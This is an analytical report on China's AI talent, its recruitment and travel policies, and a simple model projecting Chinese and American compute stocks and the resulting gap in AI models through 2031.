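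The Economist's figures look less favorable to the United States. Among Chinese NeurIPS authors with a graduate degree from abroad, 12 percent were back in China in 2019 and 28 percent in 2025. This doesn't contradict the Carnegie result, which excludes everyone who arrived after 2019. The 2025 figure includes recent graduates, who seem more willing to return, and people who studied in countries other than the United States. It may also be too high, because returnees who become professors keep publishing, while classmates who join companies like OpenAI may stop.

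Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has also fallen, by 89 percent since 2017 and by 80 percent in the last year alone, so about half of the decline happened in that year. More researchers still enter the country than leave it, according to Fortune (2026).

A few departures can matter a great deal. The ten people who left included Yang Zhilin, who later founded Moonshot, and two others who took leading roles at big Chinese technology companies. But Chinese-born researchers are just as important to American labs. When Meta set up its superintelligence lab in June 2025, seven of the 11 researchers it named were born in China (Metz and Tan, 2025, *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*).

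### DeepSeek's authors

Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution examined the careers of all 356 people credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers, up to the one on the V4 model of April 2026. They found affiliations for 271, of whom 145 (53.5 percent) had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions. Thirty-one people are credited on all seven papers, and at least ten of them have only Chinese affiliations.

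China can evidently produce frontier researchers without American universities. According to The Economist, none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025 had a foreign degree. That can be true even if some of them spent time abroad, because a visiting year or an internship gives a researcher a foreign affiliation but no degree. The first version of Johnston and Zegart's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation* found that 24 percent of DeepSeek's authors had American ties, and that most of those had spent just one year in the United States.

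The study is much weaker evidence that America fails to keep the people it trains. Johnston and Zegart report that 70.3 percent of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China, but everyone in the sample had worked on papers for a Chinese company. A sample of OpenAI's authors would show the opposite. Their finding that long stays in America didn't make people more likely to remain is based on 13 people.

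### What the recruitment programmes achieved

The Chinese state has paid scientists to come home since at least 1994, when the Chinese Academy of Sciences started its Hundred Talents Program. The Thousand Talents Program followed in 2008. It offered senior recruits a living allowance of 1 million yuan, at least 10 million yuan to set up a laboratory, and help with housing, schools and spouses' jobs, according to *Academic Career Development of Chinese Returnees With Overseas Ph.D. Degrees*. A youth branch for scientists under 40 paid a bonus of 500,000 yuan and 1 to 3 million yuan for research.

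The totals overstate how many people moved. *Bootstrapping Science?* (Ash, Cai and colleagues, 2022) reports that the programme recruited over 7,600 scientists, but the senior ones usually held only part-time posts in China. Someone could count as a recruit while still running a laboratory abroad. Western governments have investigated participants who failed to disclose their Chinese posts, although several well-publicised American prosecutions of Chinese researchers collapsed. The youth branch did require a full-time move, and 506 of the 3,589 people it selected between 2011 and 2017 never took up the post.

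SCCEI's *Evaluating the Success of China's "Young Thousand Talents" STEM Recruitment Program* summarises a study by Shi, Liu and Wang in *Science* that compared 399 early recruits to the youth branch with 73 people who had turned it down. The recruits ranked in about the top 15 percent of young scientists with Chinese surnames in the United States, but those who refused published more. Of those who refused, 89 percent already had a faculty post abroad, compared with 14 percent of those who accepted.

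After returning, the recruits published 27 percent more than similar scientists who had stayed overseas. They were also last author, the position that usually goes to the head of the laboratory, on 2.4 times as many papers. Adjusting for differences in funding and team size reduced that ratio to 1.4. Much of the gain therefore came from giving capable people money and staff, which many young scientists in America lack.

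Ash and colleagues are less positive. Using a larger group of recruits and a different comparison group, they found that recruits' output fell for about three years after the move and then recovered, leaving no net gain over six years. But the recruits' department colleagues became more productive, each publishing roughly 0.6 more papers in the long run. Either way, the programme recruited useful second-tier scientists rather than the very best, and did so slowly. Neither study covered AI companies, where a new hire joins an existing team and doesn't have to build a laboratory first.

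Since 2019 the government has kept the names of recruits secret, which makes its newer programmes hard to assess. One of them, the Qiming Plan, offers salaries above 700,000 yuan (about $100,000), plus grants and help with housing. *The PRC's 15th Five-Year Plan*, a report by the intelligence firm Strider, describes a proposal by the city of Beijing for a "New Thousand Talents Program". It would recruit 1,000 top scientists, mostly from the United States and Europe, in AI and several other fields.

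Expanding the universities has probably done more than any of these schemes. About 8 million students graduated in China in 2017, ten times as many as 20 years earlier, according to *China’s science, technology, engineering, and mathematics (STEM) research environment*. Around two-fifths of Chinese students study science, technology, engineering or mathematics, about double the American share. By 2025, nine of the ten universities where the most NeurIPS authors had been undergraduates were Chinese.

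### Travel limits

Beijing also tries to stop people from leaving. It has long restricted travel by executives of state firms and scientists in sensitive fields. In 2026 it extended these restrictions to private companies, so some leading AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek now need approval before they go abroad. According to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, Bloomberg reported in September that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also need approval, even for short trips. This isn't a general ban, and it is unclear how many families it covers.

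New rules that took effect on 15 September let officials stop citizens from leaving China if those citizens have broken technology export rules and might endanger the country's "industrial or technological security". Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that such terms are vague and easily adjusted (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026). The Ukrainian site InternetUA reports that officials had become more worried about losing technology after Meta bought the Chinese start-up Manus for $2 billion, a deal Beijing later forced Meta to undo.

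These limits probably help keep established researchers in China, but they work against the recruitment programmes. A researcher in California who is thinking of returning to China must now consider that they, and perhaps their children, may not be free to leave again. Ambitious young people in China also have a reason to go abroad before they become important enough for officials to notice.

### Who moved in 2025 and 2026

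Private companies made the most prominent hires. In February 2025 Wu Yonghui left Google DeepMind to head research at ByteDance's AI unit. Yao Shunyu left OpenAI and became Tencent's chief AI scientist, and Alibaba reportedly hired Hao Zhou from Google DeepMind, according to CNBC's *China may move toward U.S. path on AI as firms poach employees* (2026). Yao wants to build a long-term AGI organisation in China but expects progress there to come from smaller models that do basic tasks more reliably, which suggests that even a researcher from OpenAI has to adapt to the chip supply.

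There are no good counts of how many researchers move between Chinese labs, but retention payments show how worried employers are about losing staff to rivals. The chip designer Cambricon released shares worth an average of 5.57 million yuan per person to its core staff, and its share schemes cover 85 percent of its workforce. The chip-equipment maker AMEC's schemes cover more than 97 percent, according to The Next Web's *China's AI and chip firms are handing out shares* (2026).

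American policy has helped Chinese recruiters. Chinese students have faced visa delays and threats of an outright ban since 2018. In 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked about its researchers' ties to China. CNBC reports that uncertainty over immigration encourages Chinese nationals to work in China even for lower pay.

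Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, argues that such restrictions weaken the American talent base more than they harm China. The stay rates support this. If nine in ten Chinese doctoral students remain in America, turning away 100 of them deprives the country of 90 long-term researchers and prevents ten from taking their training home. Even if 28 of the 100 went home, America would still lose 72. The argument is weaker if the few who return are as influential as Yang.

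### How long it takes to get more people

Moving staff between Chinese labs would take only months, since nobody would have to emigrate or learn a new field. But pooling them in a crash programme could break up teams that work well. DeepSeek's 31 core authors have stayed together through seven papers, and the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, might resist giving them up.

Recruiting Chinese researchers back from abroad takes perhaps one to three years. A single researcher can change jobs faster, but a programme has to find candidates, persuade them and wait for them to settle in. The youth branch of the Thousand Talents programme selected 152 people in its first round in 2011 and didn't select more than 1,000 in a year until 2017.

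Beijing could afford to recruit experienced AI researchers. Paying 300 of them 10 million yuan each would cost 3 billion yuan a year, one-twentieth of the National AI Fund. But the people it most wants already have good jobs, large clusters to work on and, in many cases, families settled in America. The scientists who turned down Thousand Talents were in a similar position.

Training new researchers takes at least five years, and producing a leader takes longer. Yang Zhilin finished his first degree in 2015, completed a doctorate in America and founded Moonshot in 2023. Engineers who build chipmaking tools also need years of practice. The Shenzhen EUV prototype appeared roughly six years after the recruitment drive for chip experts began.

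### If AI does the research

These lead times would matter less if AI systems took over much of the work, as they have begun to do with coding at MiniMax and other Chinese labs. A lab could then add research capacity by running more copies of a model instead of hiring. But both the copies and their experiments need chips. If a lab doubles its researchers, human or AI, without expanding its cluster, each has half as much computing power.

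Qian points out that limited compute would become China's central bottleneck if automated coding proved to be the main route to AGI. China's growing advantage in graduates would then matter less relative to America's roughly nine-to-one lead in computing power. The people who decide which experiments deserve scarce chips might become more valuable, at least until AI can make those decisions better. China has some of these people, and a few dozen more would probably help its labs more than another 10,000 graduates.

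## How far the balance could move in one, three and five years

Even if Beijing made AGI a higher priority at the start of 2027, China would probably lose ground to the United States in compute that year, because American companies are adding chips far faster than China can make or import them. The outlook for later years depends on several uncertain numbers, and a simple model shows which matter most.

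### The model

China's stock of compute at the end of a year is last year's stock, minus the chips it retires, plus the chips it adds. It can't add more than its money will buy, or more than Chinese plants and foreign sellers supply:

S₁ = (1 − r) × S₀ + min(M ÷ p, Q + I)

Chinese labs can also use chips that they rent abroad:

U₁ = S₁ + R

| Symbol | Meaning | Central value |
|---|---|---|
| S₀, S₁ | Compute in China at the start and end of the year | 3.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 |
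| r | Share of the stock retired each year | 10 percent |
| M | Yearly spending on AI compute | $113 billion in 2027, rising 15 percent a year |
| p | Cost of one H100-equivalent, including its building | $60,000 in 2027, falling 25 percent a year |
| Q | Chinese chip output | 1.2 million in 2027, then 2, 3.5, 6 and 9 million |
| I | Imports, mostly smuggled | 0.3 million a year |
| R | Compute rented abroad | 0.5 million |
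| U₁ | Usable compute at the end of the year | |

The starting stock is an estimate and the other values are assumptions. The assumed price per H100-equivalent lies between about $40,000 for Huawei's chips and the $79,000 estimated for its whole Horinger campus. American companies pay far less. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projects that the full cost to the average buyer worldwide will be $15,000 in 2027.

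Chip output is the model's most important assumption. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. The model's figure of 2 million also includes chips with slower or smuggled memory, and chips from Huawei's rivals. In Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030, China expands its memory capacity for AI chips 18-fold from the end of 2026, which would let Huawei make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI considers a tenfold expansion reasonable for CXMT, the main supplier. Scaling the 12 million down to a tenfold expansion gives 6.7 million, and the model uses 6 million.

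Imports will probably fall from about half a million H100-equivalents in 2026, because Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro have also told customers there that they can't deliver existing orders. The model also assumes that the American licensing rule of November 2026 halves the roughly 1 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If they use as much power per H100-equivalent as OpenAI's data centres do, that is about 1.3 million, close to the 1.2 million implied by the smuggling estimates used here.

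A raised priority adds $100 billion a year to spending under the present course, and a crash programme adds 1 percent of China's GDP, about 1.4 trillion yuan or $200 billion a year. In the model, a raised priority increases chip output by 10 percent in 2027 and by 50 percent in 2031, while a crash programme increases it by 20 percent at first and eventually doubles it. These increases are guesses, but they follow the chip industry's lead times. Existing lines can change products within a year, while new plants take several years.

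In the low case, China makes half as many chips as in the central case, imports 100,000 a year and rents none. In the high case, it makes 50% more than in the central case, imports 600,000 a year and rents 2.8 million, the number forecast for 2027 before Washington changed the rules.

The United States starts with 32 million H100-equivalents. Its stock grows 2.2-fold in 2027 and then more slowly each year, down to 1.25-fold in 2031. These two rates come from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which expects shortages of chipmaking equipment to slow growth worldwide. They probably understate American growth because Europe 2031 measures compute by electricity use, and each new generation of chips does more work per watt.

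### Results

The next table gives usable compute in millions of H100-equivalents, with the low and high cases in brackets.

| | End of 2027 | End of 2029 | End of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, present course | 5.2 (3.9–7.8) | 10.1 (6.0–13.9) | 23.3 (12.2–28.3) |
| China, raised priority | 5.3 (3.9–8.5) | 11.6 (6.7–18.6) | 31.2 (16.2–41.0) |
| China, crash programme | 5.4 (4.0–8.7) | 13.2 (7.5–20.9) | 39.0 (20.1–51.6) |
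| United States | 70 | 214 | 375 |
| US lead over the present course | 14 to 1 | 21 to 1 | 16 to 1 |
| US lead over a crash programme | 13 to 1 | 16 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

At the end of 2026 the United States has about seven times as much computing power as China, counting what China rents. In the central case that ratio nearly doubles within a year, whatever Beijing does. A crash programme makes a clear difference only after about three years, and even with one, China is further behind after five years than it is now.

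In the first year of a crash programme, China keeps 90 percent of its 3.5 million H100-equivalents, or 3.15 million. Its $313 billion budget could buy 5.2 million more at $60,000 each, but its suppliers can provide only 1.74 million. It therefore ends the year with 4.9 million of its own, or 5.4 million including rented compute.

Those 1.74 million H100-equivalents cost $104 billion, less than China would have spent anyway. The extra $200 billion therefore adds only 240,000 H100-equivalents in the first year, about as many as the United States adds in a little over two days. Beijing could spend the rest of the money on chip plants, buildings and salaries, but much of it might just raise prices.

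If Washington allowed China to buy three million of Nvidia's H200s and Beijing agreed, China would gain about 12 times as much compute as it gets from the extra $200 billion.

The table below compares what China's money could buy in a given year with what suppliers could provide, again in millions of H100-equivalents.

| | 2027 | 2029 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present course: money | 1.9 | 4.4 | 10.4 |
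| Present course: supply | 1.5 | 3.8 | 9.3 |
| Raised priority: money | 3.6 | 7.4 | 15.7 |
| Raised priority: supply | 1.6 | 4.9 | 13.8 |
| Crash programme: money | 5.2 | 10.4 | 21.0 |
| Crash programme: supply | 1.7 | 5.9 | 18.3 |
| Main limit on supply | Memory and packaging | Memory and weak processors | Weak processors |

In the central case, supply is always a tighter limit than money, but only slightly on the present course. If Chinese plants do as well as in the high case, money becomes the tighter limit from the first year on the present course, from 2029 under a raised priority, and from 2030 in a crash programme. State capital would then matter much more. Beijing has good reason to spend heavily on memory and chip plants now, even though that does little for its labs in the next two years.

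Slower American growth would help China more than a crash programme would. If American investment slumped, the US stock stayed at its 2028 level of 134 million, and China kept to its present course, the US lead in 2031 would be about six to one. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that global spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year and may not keep growing quickly after 2026.

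### What pooling can do

Beijing could build a much larger AI project within months, without making or buying a single chip, by taking compute from other users.

If the Chinese state gave one project a fifth of the 3.5 million H100-equivalents in China, the project would have 700,000, almost nine times as many as DeepSeek plans to install at its data centre in Inner Mongolia. OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and used roughly half of its compute that year for research and training. The Chinese project would therefore have slightly less research compute than OpenAI had a year earlier.

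The Chinese project would compare less well with OpenAI by the end of 2026. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If it quadrupled again in 2026 and the share used for research stayed the same, OpenAI would have about 3.4 million H100-equivalents for research, five times as many as the Chinese project. OpenAI has also forecast data-centre capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027. At 12 gigawatts, and with chips no more efficient than in 2025, it would have about 11 million H100-equivalents, twice China's entire usable stock after one year of a crash programme.

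The 700,000 chips would also be less useful than a single cluster of that size, because they would be a mix of Nvidia and Chinese models spread across many cities. CSIS says China is reportedly training AI models across several data centres, but that doing this well would require a breakthrough in methods that let distant chips work without constantly waiting for one another.

Scattered chips are still useful for other parts of AI research. Dean estimated that in 2026 a leading lab would use 40 percent of its compute for training runs, 20 percent for generating training data and 28 percent for serving customers. A pooled project could train its model on the best cluster and use the others to generate data and run small experiments. It could also operate without serving customers, at least for a while.

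Taking a fifth of the national chip stock would mean taking chips from other companies. China's big internet companies reportedly use their advanced chips at full capacity, so their customers would get worse or more expensive AI services. This would also work against the AI Plus campaign. The idle chips in local data centres are mostly too weak to replace the ones taken.

Merging the labs would have bigger drawbacks than pooling their chips. Researchers would have to agree on one design and one software stack, and some of the best might leave or be pushed aside. A single project also makes each decision riskier. When DeepSeek failed to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, other Chinese labs could carry on with their own models, but the same mistake in a merged project would delay the whole country's progress.

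A secret national project would also lose the help that Chinese labs get from outsiders. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes how companies that publish their models gain users, whose work helps improve the next version. By March 2026, developers had made over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. Beijing could avoid most of these drawbacks by giving one or two existing labs far more chips and leaving the others alone. That would be closer to a raised priority than to a crash programme, and would bring most of the benefit of pooling resources.

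A ten-to-one national lead in compute isn't decisive in itself, since one well-supplied lab could be enough. But the compute such a lab needs keeps rising. CSIS expects a single leading model to need millions of chips by 2030, and thinks a mix of smuggled, weakened and domestic chips will no longer be enough by then. China can pool its chips only once, so pooling gives it perhaps a year or two.

### Which past push AI resembles

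AI is really three industries, and the five conditions for a fast push give different answers for each.

| Condition | Chips | Models | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology available from abroad | Older tools only | Published methods, but few of the best chips | Mostly |
| Cheaper with practice | Yes, but slowly | Yes | Yes |
| Large demand | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Many rival firms | In design, not in advanced manufacturing | Yes | Yes |
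| No essential input that foreigners can withhold | No | No | Mostly |

AI chips continue the push into advanced processors, which still lacks a competitive product after 12 years, largely for want of better lithography machines.

AI models look more like flash memory, where YMTC caught up within six years and then faced American restrictions. Chinese model developers also got close to the frontier quickly, partly with foreign equipment, and are now losing access to it. The comparison is imperfect because a lab can get more from its existing chips by improving its software, while a memory maker has fewer ways to make up for a missing machine.

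Applications, especially robots and other machines that use AI, have the most in common with electric cars. They need factories, suppliers and customers who will accept early versions, all of which China has. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* points out that China also controls many of the raw materials, magnets and batteries that foreign robot makers need. But it notes that China needs foreign markets to earn much from these products, and other countries may close them, as the United States has done with Chinese cars.

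A pivot could therefore achieve a lot in applications within three years, even if the gap in chips grew. A crash programme for AGI might slow that progress, because factories and hospitals would have to compete with it for chips and engineers.

### How earlier projections have done

The most detailed forecast of a Chinese pivot is part of AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Dean, who wrote its compute forecast, expected China to keep a roughly constant share of the world's compute but to unite it in a single national effort, with 90 percent of the country's AI compute devoted to AGI by the end of 2027.

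| | Forecast | Events |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million | About 20 million sold, perhaps 16 million running |
| World stock, end of 2026 | 40 million | More than 45 million made |
| Leading lab in 2025 | 1 million on average | OpenAI grew from 0.4 to 1.7 million |
| China's share | 12 to 13 percent | At most 8 percent at the end of 2026, or 10 percent with rented compute |
| One national Chinese effort | Complete by the end of 2027 | No sign by December 2026 |

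The forecast was very accurate on the world's total computing power and on OpenAI, but too high for China. It put China at about 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, out of 100 million worldwide. Even with a crash programme, China has fewer than 9 million by then in the high case. Dean assumed that Washington would keep enforcing its export controls poorly, and it largely did until the autumn of 2026.

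CSIS's forecast for the end of 2025 also overestimated China's imports. It counted 790,000 A800 and H800 chips, the weakened models that Nvidia sold in China until 2023, while ChinaTalk later estimated about 240,000.

IFP, an American think tank, made the opposite mistake when it calculated that the United States would gain 31 times as much new compute as China in 2026 if it banned all AI chip exports to China and stopped smuggling. By the estimates used here, the United States added at least 17 million H100-equivalents that year, compared with 1.1 million from Chinese plants, a ratio of about 15 to one. Smuggling narrowed the gap, while including Google's own chips in the American figure would widen it. IFP also found that selling China the B30A, a cut-down version of Nvidia's best chip, would shrink the American advantage dramatically, so the balance depends heavily on export policy.

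Sales on that scale look unlikely for now. In *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026), published in August, TrendForce called H200 shipments to China highly uncertain and expected domestic products to take nearly 90 percent of China's high-end AI chip market that year.

Two other projections are too recent to check against outcomes. Europe 2031 projects that China's share of world compute, measured by power use, will rise from about 11 percent to 15 percent by 2031. Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work, so China's present share is only about 5 percent in H100-equivalents. If that difference persisted, its 2031 share would be about 7 percent, which is what the model gives for a crash programme. Europe 2031 thus implies a higher share for China on its present course than the model does.

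Anthropic, which competes with Chinese labs and favours stricter controls, has published two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the United States further restricts access to chips and American models, and democracies gain a commanding lead. In the second, it doesn't, and China competes near the frontier. The new limits on rented chips bring events closer to the first scenario, but the limits are only weeks old.

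### From compute to capability

China is much closer to the United States in AI models than in compute. In November 2026 the writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put the American labs' lead at six to nine months and the US advantage in compute at about seven to one. Brookings puts the models' lag at several months or more. China's usable compute at the end of 2026 is about what the United States had at the end of 2024, a lag of two years.

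American labs don't use most of America's chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest ran services such as social media recommendations. The compute gap between the best American and Chinese labs may therefore be smaller than the gap between the two countries, at least for Chinese labs with rich parent companies. It may also grow faster, because OpenAI and Anthropic are adding compute more quickly than the world as a whole.

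Efficient methods have helped too. Luong credits Chinese labs with important improvements in model design, which let them stay close to the frontier with limited compute. But when labs publish their methods, American companies can apply them with far more chips, so efficiency narrows the gap permanently only if it is more useful to the lab with less compute.

Chinese labs also learn from their rivals' models through distillation, training a model on another model's answers. This is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch, but a lab can distil only a model it can use, so the method helps a follower stay close but not take the lead. American companies are now trying to stop distillation of their models. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that this crackdown and the restrictions on chips could widen the lag to as much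 as nine months.

Chinese models could plausibly be nine months behind the frontier in 2027, though the lag could easily grow beyond that. Under a crash programme in the central case, China's compute at the end of 2027 would be about where America's was nearly three years earlier. It would be four years behind by 2029 and almost five by 2031. This lag grows even when the ratio of Chinese to American compute improves, because the same ratio represents more years when American compute grows more slowly. Chinese labs have so far made up more than a year of their lag in compute through better methods, distillation and concentration. To stay within nine months of the frontier, they would have to make up much more, with less access to American models.

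All these lags are between models that the public can use. If an American lab keeps its strongest model for its own research, the real gap is larger than these lags suggest, and outsiders can't measure it.

### If AI speeds up AI research

AI 2027 assumes that AI will greatly speed up AI research. In Dean's forecast, AI quadruples the pace of progress at the leading lab in early 2027 and raises it 50-fold by the third quarter. Even a much smaller speedup would matter to a country that is behind.

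Even if the pace of AI progress only doubled, a lag of the same length would matter more. If Chinese labs sped up as American labs did but stayed nine months behind, American labs would make as much progress in those nine months as they used to make in 18.

Chinese labs might not speed up as much as the leader. Suppose a Chinese lab starts nine months behind and continues at the old pace for a year, while the leader moves twice as fast. The leader makes what would have been 24 months of progress at the old pace and the Chinese lab makes 12, so the gap grows to 21 months. If the Chinese lab moved at one and a half times the old pace, the gap would be 15 months. It would probably speed up somewhat, because Chinese labs already use AI to write much of their code and can build on published research. But methods for automating research may spread less easily than model designs.

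A shortage of chips would probably also hurt more. Dean expected a leading lab to increase the share of its compute spent on experiments from 6 percent in 2026 to 35 percent by late 2027. But if automated research mainly discovers ways to use less compute, a lab with a few hundred thousand good chips might be able to follow quite closely.

If Beijing started a crash programme in January 2027, about 85 percent of the extra compute it would add by the end of 2031, relative to the present course, would arrive after 2029. That compute could still help if AI research continues at roughly its present pace for five years or more. If the leading labs pull away before 2029, most of the new chips will come too late, and pooling the chips China already has is the only large step Beijing could take in time without help from abroad.
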